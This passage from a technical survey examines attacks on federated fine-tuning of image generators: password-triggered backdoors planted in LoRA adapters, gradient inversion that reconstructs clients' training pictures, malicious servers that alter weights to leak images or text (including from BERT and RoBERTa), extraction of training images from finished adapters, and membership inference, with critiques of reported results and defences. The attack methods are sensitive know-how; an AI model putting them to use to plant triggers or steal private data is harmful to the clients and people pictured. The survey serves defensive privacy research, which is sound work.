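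An attacker on an image generator can target its cross-attention layers, which the language models in these experiments lack. The prompt enters the U-Net through the key and value matrices in these layers, and PoisonLoRA's password attack changes only those matrices. LoRA's low rank does little to prevent this, because redirecting a single text vector takes a rank-1 change. The change also affects other prompts to the extent that their vectors overlap with the redirected one. This effect is small for a password, which overlaps little with ordinary prompts, but larger for "cool car", which overlaps heavily with "car".

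Choosing which layers to train can therefore block some attacks. A federation that freezes the text encoder blocks MasqLoRA in its published form, and one that trains only self-attention layers also blocks PoisonLoRA's edits to the cross-attention matrices. Li and colleagues attribute style mostly to self-attention, so a group of artists might accept training only those layers. This would be a poor choice for hospitals that need the generator to follow the medical findings named in a prompt. Li and colleagues' system trains adapters in both the U-Net and the text encoder, which leaves it open to MasqLoRA's method.

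Image generators also lack a simple accuracy test. A server with a few hundred labelled news articles would detect the 26% fall in accuracy that AugMP causes. An image server has FID and CLIP scores, which would reveal a ruined generator but would barely change under MasqLoRA or PoisonLoRA. The researchers could measure attack success only because they knew the trigger and the target. A server that doesn't know them could generate pictures from common words and use a vision model to check for logos, web addresses or prohibited content. This might expose the "sportswear" attack but would be very unlikely to find a secret password.

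## Reconstructing training images from shared gradients

A malicious client has to change the shared generator to do harm, but a curious server can try to recover training images just by analysing clients' uploads. The basic method is gradient matching, which works back from a gradient to an image.

### Gradient matching

The server knows the model's weights and the client's gradient g. It starts with a guess x̂, often pure noise, and computes the gradient that the client would have sent if x̂ had been its picture. It then measures the distance between the two gradients, works out how each pixel of x̂ affects that distance, and adjusts the pixels to reduce it. An attack repeats this thousands of times:

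minimise over x̂: D(∇L(x̂), g) + λω(x̂)

Here D is the distance, ω is a penalty for unnatural pictures (for example, those whose neighbouring pixels differ wildly), and λ is the penalty's weight. Two early attacks on image classifiers are standard baselines. Deep Leakage from Gradients (DLG) uses Euclidean distance and no penalty, and Inverting Gradients (IG) uses cosine similarity and a smoothness penalty.

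An attacker can sometimes calculate a training input directly from the gradients, without a search. If a layer computes Wx + b for a single input x, and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, then the gradient for W is δxᵀ and the gradient for b is δ. Dividing a row of the W gradient by the matching entry of the b gradient gives x exactly. With several inputs, the gradients add up, and the division gives a mixture of the inputs.

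In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran IG against image classifiers for 24,000 iterations per attack. Larger batches, higher resolution, deeper networks and better-trained networks all gave worse reconstructions. Their theoretical bound on the error grows with the square root of the product of batch size and number of pixel values, so going from 32 by 32 to 512 by 512 pixels raises it 16-fold. The proof assumes a strongly convex objective, which neural networks do not have, so the bound is only a rough guide.

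Training makes the client's pictures harder to reconstruct because a well-trained network produces similar gradients for different pictures. Pictures that resemble each other are also harder to reconstruct. In batches of four CIFAR-10 pictures, the PSNR of the reconstructions fell from 22.0 to 14.0 dB as the number of pictures with the same label rose from none to four. An artist whose pictures all share one style might gain some protection in this way, although diffusion training has no labels and Guo and colleagues did not test it.

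Running several training steps between uploads also helps protect the images. On CIFAR-100, a server that knew every local training setting and simulated the client's steps reached 11.5 to 15.2 dB, while one that treated the upload as a single gradient reached 10.5 to 11.6 dB. A plain grey square would score about 11.5 dB, because CIFAR-100 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.27.

An attack can match the shared gradient almost perfectly and still fail to recover the training image. In an experiment on federated fine-tuning with 28 by 28 sketches, *Federated Art Chase* (2026) reduced the gradient mismatch from 10.86 to 0.0156. The attack produced a clean line, loop, rectangle, triangle and star. These were typical examples of the right classes, so the server learned what kind of thing the client had drawn, but they were poor copies of the private drawings. Their average PSNR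 was 8.65 dB, compared with 10.41 dB for an all-black canvas. PSNR penalises small shifts, so a sketch with misplaced lines can score lower than a blank canvas.

A realistic picture is also weak evidence of leakage if the attacker uses a pretrained generator. Guo and colleagues gave one such attack random noise instead of the real gradient, and it still produced plausible pictures of the right class because it had the label. A convincing test has to compare the reconstruction with the private original.

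### GIDM, an attack on federated diffusion models

Huang, Hong and colleagues (2024) presented the first gradient inversion attack on federated diffusion training in *Gradient Inversion of Federated Diffusion Models*. (They are a different group from the one that built the ink-painting relay.) The attack targets DDPMs, which are diffusion models without text prompts and which *DataStealing* also attacked. The client trains the whole network, without LoRA, and sends the gradient for one picture at a time to an honest-but-curious server.

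In the easier version, the server chooses the timestep t and the noise ε and sends them to the client along with the model. Only the picture is then unknown:

minimise over x̂₀: ‖∇‖ε − ε̂(√ᾱₜ x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε, t)‖² − g‖

The inner part is the diffusion loss, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Adapted versions of DLG and IG, which adjust pixels directly, could not recover the 49,152 values of a 128 by 128 colour picture. They produced roughly the right colours but no recognisable object.

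GIDM narrows the search with the trained generator, which the server has anyway once training ends. It works in two phases:

1. **Search through the generator.** The attack adjusts the starting noise that it feeds to the generator, not the pixels. Every candidate is therefore a plausible face or bedroom. Over 5,000 to 8,000 iterations, the colours soon match the private picture and the outlines follow slowly.
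2. **Pixel refinement.** The attack takes the result and adjusts its pixels directly for another 1,500 to 2,000 iterations. This corrects details such as hair and background.

The first phase, the generator search, takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues estimate that each iteration requires a full run of the generator, about 1,000 denoising steps, so 5,000 iterations would take 5 million passes through the network for one picture. Running this phase for longer does not replace the second phase. In one example, 15,000 iterations did not reproduce the private picture.

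The table gives results for 128 by 128 pixel images of CelebA faces and LSUN bedrooms when the attacker knows the noise and timestep. The preprint's PSNR figures assume a maximum pixel value of 255, but its reconstruction errors are consistent with pixel values between 0 and 1. The figures here are corrected to that range, which makes them about 48 dB lower than the printed ones.

| Method | CelebA PSNR | CelebA SSIM | CelebA LPIPS | LSUN PSNR | LSUN SSIM | LSUN LPIPS |
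|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted DLG | 18.0 dB | 0.39 | 0.67 | 17.2 dB | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Adapted IG | 14.3 dB | 0.30 | 0.75 | 14.3 dB | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Generator search only | 22.2 dB | 0.71 | 0.11 | 18.6 dB | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| GIDM, both phases | 31.4 dB | 0.91 | 0.04 | 41.5 dB | 0.99 | 0.003 |

An SSIM of 0.99 means a nearly exact copy, so the attack leaked the private picture rather than just generating a plausible one. The search began with an unrelated face or room, so the details specific to the private picture came from the gradient. The table does not show how much the results vary between pictures.

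### When the client keeps its noise and timestep secret

In ordinary training the client does not share the timestep t or the noise ε, so GIDM+, the second attack in the preprint, has to recover both along with the image. It optimises the image together with a score for each possible timestep, and picks the timestep with the highest score. Every 50 iterations it switches between holding the noise fixed and optimising it too.

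The noise doubles the number of unknown values, but it is not free to take any value. The client's gradient depends on the noisy picture xₜ, which enters the network, and also on ε, which the loss compares with the network's prediction. If the attack finds both, the picture follows by subtraction:

x₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε)/√ᾱₜ

Late timesteps protect the client better because the division magnifies errors more. With the preprint's noise schedule, it multiplies an error in xₜ at the last of 1,000 steps by about 160.

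GIDM+ worked only on 32 by 32 pictures, from a dataset given as CIFAR-100 in one place in the preprint and CIFAR-10 in another. It scored 0.54 on SSIM and 0.14 on LPIPS, compared with 0.25 and 0.32 for adapted IG, which had to estimate the noise and timestep. GIDM+'s MSE of 0.36 is hard to interpret. It would be worse than a plain grey square if pixel values ran from 0 to 1 and almost perfect if they ran up to 255, and neither fits the SSIM. The attack probably recovered recognisable pictures with clear errors.

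In the published version, *GIDM*, Huang, Hong and colleagues (2025) report near-identical reconstructions of faces and bedrooms at 128 by 128 without knowing the timestep t or the noise ε. They search for the timestep and noise in both phases, which may explain the improvement over the preprint. In one example, leaving the timestep at a random value produced almost random pixels, while doing the same with the noise produced a face without the right details. The timestep matters more to the reconstruction, but keeping it secret gives less protection because a server could try all 1,000 values.

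A client that sends the full gradient for one picture therefore can't rely on keeping the noise secret as a defence. Neither version of the attack was tested on a realistic upload, which would combine many pictures and several training steps. Both versions also target models that work directly on pixels, and they use the gradient of every weight, most of which a LoRA client never sends.

### What LoRA gradients contain

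Take one adapted layer with input x and output (W₀ + (α/r)BA)x, and let δ again be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. Full fine-tuning would give the server δxᵀ. With LoRA, the chain rule gives

gradient for B = (α/r) δ(Ax)ᵀ

gradient for A = (α/r) Bᵀδxᵀ

Training usually starts with B at zero, so the gradient for A is also zero at first. The gradient for B depends on x only through Ax, which has r values, and through δ. If x has 320 values and the rank is 4, the server gets 4 numbers about x from Ax. It gets them only up to a common scale, because doubling Ax and halving δ leaves the gradient unchanged. Changes to x in the other 316 directions affect the gradient only through δ.

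Suppose r = 1, α = 1, A = (1, 0, 2), x = (3, 1, 2) and δ = (1, −1). Then Ax = 7 and the gradient for B is (7, −7). The input (7, 0, 0) gives the same Ax, so the server cannot use this gradient to tell the two inputs apart. If training has moved B to (0.1, 0.3), then Bᵀδ = −0.2 and the gradient for A is −0.2 × (3, 1, 2) = (−0.6, −0.2, −0.4), which is a multiple of x.

LoRA therefore hides more at the very start of training than later. The protection can end within the first round if a client takes more than one step. With plain gradient descent at learning rate η, the change in A after two steps is

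η²(α/r)² A G₁ᵀG₂

where G₁ and G₂ are the gradients that full fine-tuning would have given at each step. For a single input, every row of this matrix is a multiple of x. At a learning rate of 0.0001, η² is 10⁻⁸, so rounding may erase the change. Adam, an optimiser widely used for LoRA, behaves differently because it rescales each entry of the gradient by its recent size. Its first step keeps little more than the signs of B's gradient, but its later steps can enlarge the small gradient of A.

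FFA-LoRA freezes A, so clients never send the gradient that contains x in full. *LoRA and Privacy* (2026) considers the same design and notes that only B needs protection, because A and W₀ do not depend on private data. Freezing A also means that the server sees the same r directions in every round, whereas a changing A would reveal new ones.

### Many positions, many steps and a compressed picture

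A real layer processes more than one input. Stable Diffusion's largest attention layers divide a 512 by 512 picture into 64 × 64 = 4,096 positions, each with its own vector of 320 values. The gradient adds up all the positions:

gradient for B = (α/r) Σₚ δₚ(Axₚ)ᵀ = (α/r) GAᵀ

gradient for A = (α/r) Σₚ Bᵀδₚxₚᵀ = (α/r) BᵀG

G is the gradient that full fine-tuning would have given, and with LoRA the server receives two low-rank projections of it. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* uses this relationship between the LoRA gradients and G to improve training. At rank 4, the gradient for B in one such layer has 320 × 4 = 1,280 numbers, which summarise 4,096 positions. The gradient for A, once it is no longer zero, gives four mixtures of 4,096 vectors. Simple division cannot separate these vectors, so the attacker has to match the gradients of all the layers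 at once.

If the client trains on one picture, the gradients contain more numbers than that search has unknowns. At rank 4, the B matrices in the attention layers of Stable Diffusion v1.5 hold 399,360 numbers and the A matrices 397,824, which together equal the size of the upload in the Flower example. One picture's code has 16,384 unknown values, and its noise has another 16,384. The B gradients alone supply about 12 numbers for each unknown, although many may repeat the same information.

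Each Flower client has 400 training pictures, whose codes contain 6.55 million values, about eight times as many as the upload contains. One upload therefore cannot determine all these values, though it could still expose a few unusual pictures or features that many pictures share. The clients in the ink-painting relay had only four paintings each, or 65,536 values, far fewer than the roughly 1.6 million numbers in a rank-8 adapter. By this measure, clients with the fewest pictures are most at risk.

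Training for many steps can make reconstruction harder in some ways and easier in others. The server does not know the order of the pictures or the noise and timestep drawn at each step, and the weights change between steps. But if the client trains on the same few pictures often enough, the random draws partly average out, and the total change in the weights approaches an average gradient that depends mainly on the pictures. The server could simulate this gradient with its own random draws.

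The compressed picture code has 48 times fewer values than the picture, so the attacker has a smaller space to search. However, the client adds noise to the code before the network receives it, so the attacker still has to remove that noise and pass the result through the decoder. Because the decoder is trained to produce realistic pictures, a slightly wrong code may come out as a sharp face with the wrong features. Gradient matching would not reveal the error, since the loss does not depend on the decoded pixels.

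Some of the leaked inputs are text. In cross-attention, the key and value matrices act on the vectors of the text prompt, so their gradients contain information about the client's captions. For a hospital, a caption that names a medical finding may be nearly as sensitive as the X-ray.

### LoRA attacks without poisoned weights

Experiments on reconstructing private images from federated LoRA gradients have used vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them with attention layers. The models in these experiments classify images rather than generate them. Guo and colleagues recovered small images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA fairly well but failed on ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels. Smaller transformers leaked less, possibly because their adapters have fewer parameters.

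In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) found that images reconstructed from LoRA gradients often have their patches in the wrong places. They started with GIAS, an existing attack that searches through a pretrained generator and then adjusts the generator itself. They had the server add trainable positional embeddings to every transformer block. These vectors encode where each patch belongs. Clients train them and upload the vectors' gradients along with those of the adapter and the classification layer.

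This gives the server a separate signal for each patch position, and the signal does not pass through the LoRA projection. The effect is large:

| Test | GIAS, PSNR / SSIM | GIAS with positional embeddings, PSNR / SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 picture, B starts at zero | 13.5 dB / 0.24 | 23.5 dB / 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 picture, A and B start random | 15.8 dB / 0.34 | 25.9 dB / 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10, batch of 4 | 12.1 dB / 0.13 | 21.0 dB / 0.63 |
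| CelebA at 128 by 128, 1 picture | 11.7 dB / 0.24 | 19.5 dB / 0.59 |
| Stanford Cars at 64 by 64, 1 picture | 9.0 dB / 0.07 | 20.8 dB / 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 pictures over 8 local steps | 10.8 dB / 0.08 | 13.6 dB / 0.24 |

The paper's headline PSNR of 25.91 dB comes from the second row. Standard LoRA gives about 2.4 dB less, as the algebra would suggest, because it starts with B at zero, which makes the gradient for A zero. Results also varied widely between pictures, with a standard deviation of about 6 dB for single CIFAR-10 pictures.

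The main single-image test used rank 128, far above the ranks of 4 to 16 in the federated image generators described earlier. At rank 16, the positional embeddings still improved PSNR by 10.7 dB, so lowering the rank did not remove the threat. Larger batches protected clients better. With the embeddings, PSNR fell to 13.7 dB for a batch of 16 and 11.8 dB for 32.

Badiya and colleagues call the server honest but curious because it announces the architecture and the embeddings slightly improve accuracy (from 97.7% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10). The term fits poorly, since the server chose the architecture with reconstruction in mind. For a federation that shares only A and B, the column without the embeddings is more relevant. A plain grey square would score about 12 dB on CIFAR-10, so 13.5 dB is a weak reconstruction, even though the attack also had a pretrained generator and the gradient of the classification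 layer.

The embeddings have no direct equivalent in Stable Diffusion's U-Net, which does not use trainable position vectors for the picture. A server could add some, but clients would see the extra parameters in the model they received. GIDM shows how much a diffusion model can help as a prior, and an attack on LoRA gradients could use the shared generator in the same way. (The attack in *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) also uses a diffusion model, but as the attacker's tool for working with noisy gradients.)

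### Servers that alter the pretrained model

A malicious server can avoid the search by sending clients a model that copies their data into the gradients. *Gradient Inversion Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Sami, Sen and colleagues, CVPR 2025) presents such an attack, called PEFTLeak. It targets federated fine-tuning of vision transformer classifiers with bottleneck adapters, not image generators with LoRA. A bottleneck adapter is a small add-on module that squeezes its input through a narrow layer with a bias and an activation function, then expands it again.

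The server first changes the frozen layers so that each patch travels through the network almost unaltered. It then sets the weights of the adapter's neurons so that each one responds to patches from one position in the picture. Their biases act as a series of rising thresholds. If exactly one patch is strong enough to activate neuron j but too weak for neuron j + 1, subtracting their gradients removes everything else:

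patch vector = (∇wⱼ − ∇wⱼ₊₁)/(∇bⱼ − ∇bⱼ₊₁)

Here w and b are a neuron's weights and bias. This is the division for a single input again, with the server arranging for there to be only one. With 64 neurons in each adapter, the attack recovered most patches even from large batches:

| Dataset | Picture size | Batch size | Patches recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 32 by 32 | 32 | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 by 32 | 128 | 72.6% |
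| TinyImageNet | 64 by 64 | 32 | About 81% |
| ImageNet | 224 by 224 | 8 | 90% |
| ImageNet | 224 by 224 | 64 | 62.6% |

The recovered patches had an average SSIM of 0.74 on CIFAR-10, 0.88 on CIFAR-100 and 0.76 on TinyImageNet. A smaller adapter slows the attack but does not stop it. With 8 neurons, the server recovered only one patch of an example picture in the first round, but by changing the thresholds each round, it recovered the whole picture after five rounds.

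PEFTLeak does not carry over directly to LoRA because LoRA has no bias or activation function between its two matrices. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) therefore presents a different attack for LoRA, mainly on language models that classify text. The description here swaps the paper's A and B because *MineGrad* writes the two matrices in the opposite order.

The server reverses the usual initialization by sending A = 0 and a B with a single 1 in each column. The product BA is still zero, but the gradient for B is now zero, while the gradient for A, which contains x in full, is not. Each row of A's gradient is a weighted sum of the vectors for all the words in the text. The server also changes the pretrained model's position codes and final layer so that one word dominates each sum. A rank-r adapter can reveal up to r words in one layer, and the server uses several layers to recover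 more.

At rank 4, with adapters in four layers, the attack recovered texts of 16 tokens (words or parts of words) almost perfectly from RoBERTa-base, with BLEU scores between 0.98 and 1. For BERT-large the scores were 0.73 to 0.82. The attack recovered 97.8% to 99.8% of the tokens from batches of 8 texts, depending on the dataset, and 41.6% to 52.2% from batches of 64. Recovery from batches relies on searching a fixed vocabulary for words that fit a mixture, and images have no such vocabulary.

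A low rank gave little protection here either. The attack worked as well at rank 2 with enough layers as at rank 16 with one. The team also attacked a vision transformer at rank 4 and recovered pictures with an average LPIPS of 0.20 on CIFAR-10 and 0.21 on CIFAR-100, over 100 pictures. The recovered pictures were close to the originals, though less exact than GIDM's best results.

Both attacks ruin the model for its real task. Sami and colleagues argue that clients may not notice, because training often runs in the background and *MineGrad* needs only one round. When Badiya and colleagues tested PEFTLeak in a full federated training run, the model's accuracy collapsed, and the attack failed once the clients' training had changed the poisoned weights. Clients of an image generator can check for damage more easily than clients of a classifier, since they can generate a few pictures before training.

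Clients have an even simpler defence if the base model is public. A client can avoid running weights that the server has altered by downloading Stable Diffusion from its publisher, or by comparing its copy's checksum with the published one. This blocks PEFTLeak and MineGrad as published, but the server still chooses the A and B it sends each round. It could send A = 0 and a nonzero B with an unaltered base model, and the client's generated pictures would look normal because BA is zero. From the first step, the gradient for A would then contain mixtures of the layer's inputs. The server would still have to separate thousands of positions by gradient matching, but it would have removed the protection provided by LoRA's usual initialisation. A client can detect this trick by checking whether A is zero.

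Averaging the uploads before the server can read them, adding noise and pruning small gradients could also limit these attacks, though they somewhat hinder training or the detection of poisoned updates. None of these defences helps if a public adapter's finished weights reveal the training images. *Risks When Sharing LoRA Fine-Tuned Diffusion Model Weights* (2024) examines this separate risk for Stable Diffusion v1.4.

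## Reconstructing training images from finished adapters and learned tokens

Clients usually upload an adapter after many training steps, which makes gradient matching harder. But an attacker can load a finished adapter into the base model and generate pictures, which is impossible with a gradient. Training has made those pictures more like the client's own.

*Navigating Heterogeneity and Privacy in One-Shot Federated Learning with Diffusion Models* (2024) describes sampling from a client's model as a more logical attack than gradient inversion. Sampling doesn't need planted triggers like those in *DataStealing*, because the adapter already learns what the private images look like during normal training. The attacker only has to find an input that makes the model generate them.

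### Copies, likenesses and membership

Suppose a photographer trains an adapter on five pictures of her daughter. An attacker might recover an exact copy of one of them, with the same pose, clothes and background, or generate new pictures with a recognisable likeness of the daughter. An attacker who already has a picture of the daughter, perhaps from a school website, might also try to find out whether it was one of the five, which is called membership inference.

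How much each leak matters depends on the data. A generated X-ray that resembles a patient's probably identifies nobody, but confirming that the patient's X-ray was in a hospital's tuberculosis collection reveals a diagnosis. A likeness of someone's face is enough to do harm. Artists who pool their styles want the shared generator to produce images that resemble their work, so they would worry mainly about copies.

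### Reading a face from an adapter's weights

In *Risks When Sharing LoRA Fine-Tuned Diffusion Model Weights*, Dixi Yao attacked adapters trained on three to six pictures to make Stable Diffusion v1.4 draw one person or object. The user ties the subject to a trigger word, a random string of 4 to 11 letters, and anyone who knows the word can use it in a prompt to generate the subject. Yao assumed an honest-but-curious server that has the adapter and the public base model but not the trigger word, the captions or the training pictures.

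The server first trains an encoder, a network that takes an adapter's weights as input and returns a substitute for the text prompt. It does this with public pictures:

1. The server fine-tunes an adapter on one person from a public face dataset.
2. It feeds the adapter's 128 matrices, about 1.6 million numbers, to the encoder.
3. It gives the encoder's output to the adapted generator in place of a prompt, and has the generator predict the noise in noisy versions of that person's pictures.
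4. It adjusts the encoder to reduce the prediction error.

With H for the encoder, Δ for the adapter and s for the number of fine-tuning steps, the training objective is the usual diffusion loss:

minimise over H: E ‖ε − ε̂_Δ(zₜ, t, H(Δ, s))‖²

Because H also receives s, it can learn from partially trained adapters as well as finished ones, which reduces the fine-tuning needed from about 100 million steps to 100,000. To attack a client, the server runs the encoder once on the client's adapter and generates a picture from the result.

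Yao trained the encoder on 5,000 of the 6,217 people in CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photographs, and tested it on the others. For objects, Yao trained it on ImageNet and tested it on a separate collection of toys, pets and similar subjects. The table compares the attack with the adapter's own output and with two earlier attacks, which search for training data that would explain the final weights. CLIP similarity here compares generated pictures with the private ones, not with a prompt. DINO is another network used in the same way.

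| Source of the pictures | Faces recognised | CLIP similarity, faces | DINO similarity, objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter with its trigger word | 99% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Yao's attack | 99% | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Geiping et al. | 1.0% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Buzaglo et al. | 1.3% | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The attack generates images that resemble the person almost as closely as those made with the trigger word. It works on 512 by 512 pixel images, whereas Guo and colleagues could not invert LoRA gradients at 224 by 224. On Stable Diffusion v2.1, a face recogniser identified the person in 97% of the reconstructions. Withholding part of the adapter would protect a client very little, since the rate was still 88% when the encoder received only 32 of the 128 matrices.

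The attack recovers a likeness. Yao counts a reconstruction as a leak if it shows the same person in any pose, and does not test whether it copies a particular photograph. The object scores are less impressive than the face scores, because even the failed attacks reached 0.68 and 0.77. Yao also does not compare the attack with prompting the adapted model for "a human face". An adapter trained on one person may draw that person for any face prompt, although Yao included 200 ordinary pictures in each training run, which should make this less likely. Yao found that many different embeddings produce the private identity, so a much simpler search might work too.

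Yao then tested two defences that add noise under differential privacy, DPDM and DPGM. The privacy budget ε controls the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε means more noise. The table gives the share of pictures in which the recogniser identified the private person:

| ε | DPDM, adapter's own pictures | DPDM, reconstructions | DPGM, adapter's own pictures | DPGM, reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
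| 10 | 96% | 74% | 98% | 91% |
| 2 | 91% | 3.1% | 98% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 3.1% | 97% | 71% |

Yao concludes that no existing defence protects the pictures without ruining the adapter. With DPDM at ε = 2, however, the attack fails and the adapter still draws a recognisable person 91% of the time, which seems to contradict this conclusion. Yao relies instead on the CLIP similarity of the adapter's own pictures, which fell from 0.88 to 0.73, about the level of the failed attacks, and on example pictures of Elon Musk that no longer looked like him. The recogniser and the CLIP score give conflicting results on whether the adapter still works, so the experiment does not settle whether DPDM is a usable defence.

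Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) did not study privacy, but their results in *Adapters as Data* offer some support for Yao's pessimism. They added random noise to finished adapters that each generate one synthetic face. When the noise had half the standard deviation of the adapter weights, the people were still broadly recognisable. At three quarters, most of the pictures no longer showed faces. This leaves little room for noise that hides a person's identity but keeps the adapter useful. Noise added during training may do less damage, because later steps can partly correct for it.

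### Extracting copies with FineXtract

Wu, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, went after exact copies. Their method, FineXtract, compares the generator before and after fine-tuning. It assumes that fine-tuning moves the generator part of the way from the base model's distribution of pictures to the distribution q of the training pictures:

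p_tuned(x) ∝ p_base(x)^(1−λ) · q(x)^λ

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with training. A diffusion model's noise prediction is proportional to the gradient of log p. Taking logarithms therefore turns the product into a sum, and solving for q gives

ε̂_q = ε̂_tuned + (w − 1)(ε̂_tuned − ε̂_base), with w = 1/λ

At each denoising step, FineXtract moves the tuned model's prediction further in the direction that fine-tuning moved it, by w − 1 times the original change. If λ is 0.2, then w is 5. If the base model predicts 0.2 and the tuned model predicts 0.3, FineXtract uses 0.3 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 0.7.

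Most fine-tuning uses captions. For a known caption c, the formula becomes

ε̂_q(xₜ, t, c) ≈ ε̂_tuned(xₜ, t, c) + (w′ − 1)(ε̂_tuned(xₜ, t, c) − ε̂_base(xₜ, t)) + k ε̂_base(xₜ, t)

Wu and colleagues set w′ to 5 for LoRA and 3 for full fine-tuning. Their derivation implies that k cannot be negative, but k = −0.02 worked best, so the formula is better seen as a good heuristic than an exact result.

FineXtract generates 50 pictures for every training picture and groups those that resemble one another, because a memorised picture should appear repeatedly while the generator's other outputs vary. It raises the similarity threshold until the number of groups equals the number of training pictures, then keeps the most central picture of each group. Generating the 500 candidates for ten training pictures would take about half an hour on one A100 GPU.

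The main tests used Stable Diffusion v1.4 with ten paintings by each of 20 artists and four to six photographs of each of 30 objects. The LoRA adapters had rank 64. Wu and colleagues also attacked ten models that users had published on Hugging Face, trained on 5 to 138 pictures. They used a copy-detection network to score similarity from 0 to 1, and counted a training picture as extracted if any output scored above a strict threshold of 0.7 or a loose one of 0.6.

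| Training pictures | Full fine-tuning, strict / loose | LoRA, strict / loose |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 6% / 22% | 1% / 5% |
| Objects | 25% / 45% | 4% / 18% |
| Published models | 13% / 38% | 2% / 11% |

The abstract gives an extraction rate of about 20% in most cases, but LoRA comes close to that only for objects under the loose threshold. Under the strict threshold, the attack recovered about two of the 200 paintings. LoRA therefore seems to leak likenesses far more readily than copies. Federated image generators use lower ranks, from 4 to 16, which would probably leak even fewer copies, but Wu and colleagues kept the rank fixed, so they did not test this.

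A federated server is well placed to run this attack because it holds the models from before and after fine-tuning by design, and it can choose which earlier model to compare against. If it uses the adapter it sent out, the difference isolates one client's training in that round. But one round may change the adapter only slightly, which makes λ small and requires a large w, and Wu and colleagues found that strong guidance produces unrealistic pictures. If the server uses the original base model instead, the difference is larger but also includes the effects of other clients' training in earlier rounds.

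The server also needs the captions. In tests with full fine-tuning on four artists, the loose extraction rate was 35% with the exact caption and zero with an empty one. However, the weights reveal part of the caption. In the first trained layer that takes text as input, plain gradient descent adds multiples of the caption's text vectors, so an attacker can search for the words that the change in that layer responds to most strongly. From "art style of Fauvism henri matisse", the search recovered "henri paintings matisse". Three-word captions recovered this way gave an extraction rate of 15%. Longer captions were harder to recover.

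Wu and colleagues tested caption recovery only with full fine-tuning. In a LoRA adapter, the random starting values of the matrix A would obscure the text vectors, but a federated server can subtract the starting values it sent out.

### Confirming that a picture was used

In membership inference, the attacker adds noise to a picture it already has and checks how well the model predicts that noise, so the model doesn't have to generate an image. Good predictions alone are weak evidence that the picture was in the training data, because a diffusion model can also denoise pictures it wasn't trained on. *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* (2026) therefore examines how the accuracy of the predictions changes when the attacker changes the caption.

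LoFIT, a method for detecting whether a picture was in a model's training set, reached an AUROC of 0.896 to 0.954 on Stable Diffusion v1.4 models fine-tuned on three datasets. AUROC is the probability that a random training picture scores higher than a random outside picture, so 0.5 is chance. On the pretrained Stable Diffusion v1.5, LoFIT reached only 0.602. Fine-tuning on a small collection exposes membership much more than pretraining on a huge one. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) lists two variants of LoRA training designed to hide membership.

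### Learned words that redraw a client's pictures

Clients can share a learned word instead of an adapter, which makes the shared update much smaller. Textual inversion freezes the whole generator and learns one new word, stored as a vector, that stands for the subject of a few pictures. In *RELIC*, Chen and colleagues had 50 clients jointly learn such a word using Stable Diffusion v2. The first experiment used 112 photographs of clematis flowers, and the second used 36 photographs of one person's face. Each client held pictures of one colour or style, and five clients trained in each of 30 rounds.

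Without any special attack, the server can put a client's word into the prompt "a photo of" and get pictures that closely resemble the client's. In the example, a client with five photographs leaked more than a client with three because its word produced better pictures. Chen and colleagues support this with example pictures and report no leakage score. The word's vector has 512 numbers, far too few to store several photographs. It directs the base model to things the model can already draw, so the leaked pictures are normally likenesses rather than copies.

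Averaging the words harmed the shared result. The averaged word produced generic flowers without the distinctive features of clematis, even though every client had trained on clematis. RELIC addresses both problems by splitting the word into a shared part u and a part that stays with the client:

û = WₛF + u × (WₜV)

F contains features of the client's picture, and V contains the vectors for the rest of the prompt. The client keeps the matrices Wₛ and Wₜ, which capture what is specific to its pictures, and uploads only u. To keep the clients' words compatible, an extra loss term pulls each client's encoded prompts towards shared averages, which Chen and colleagues call prototypes.

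Pictures generated from the uploaded part showed common features of the flower and did not identify the client. Chen and colleagues describe this as a privacy guarantee, but they prove no limit on what the server can learn. The remedy also requires each client to upload its own prototypes, which are computed from prompts containing the full personalised word û. These prototypes could carry some of the detail that the client meant to withhold, but no experiment tested this.

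### Split fine-tuning

In split learning, the client runs the first layers of the model and sends their output to a server, which runs most of the rest. Wang, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Unraveling Elevated Data Leakage in Split Learning for Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion Models*, tested this setup with LoRA on Stable Diffusion v1.4. The client's output, unlike an uploaded adapter, describes the particular picture in the current training step, so the server can try to reconstruct that picture exactly.

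The server starts from a grey picture and adjusts it over 20,000 iterations until it produces the output that the client sent. The server lacks the client's current adapter, but the public base model with a random adapter worked about as well as the client's exact model. Sending the output of a later layer does not protect the images. A U-Net passes the results of its early blocks directly to its late ones, so a client that runs more blocks has to send the early results as well. Wang and colleagues found that the reconstructions became clearer as the client ran more blocks, even though its share of the trainable parameters rose from 6% to 36%.

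A second attack trains a decoder on public pictures to reverse the client's layers. With a public face dataset, it restored some facial features, but the people remained hard to identify. On 100 brain scans, it reached a PSNR of 12.2 dB and an SSIM of 0.41, and the examples showed little more than faint outlines. The scores for the search-based attack on the same scans are unusable because its MSE of 1.71 is impossible if both pictures have pixel values between 0 and 1.

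Wang and colleagues propose randomly deleting parts of the compressed picture before it enters the U-Net. They report that this preserves the quality of fine-tuning and prevents an attacker from extracting key features. But it lowered the PSNR of the decoder's reconstructions only to 12.1 dB and their SSIM to 0.37. Adding heavy noise to the intermediate output lowered them to 9.4 dB and 0.12 but badly harmed fine-tuning.

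### How much averaging should help

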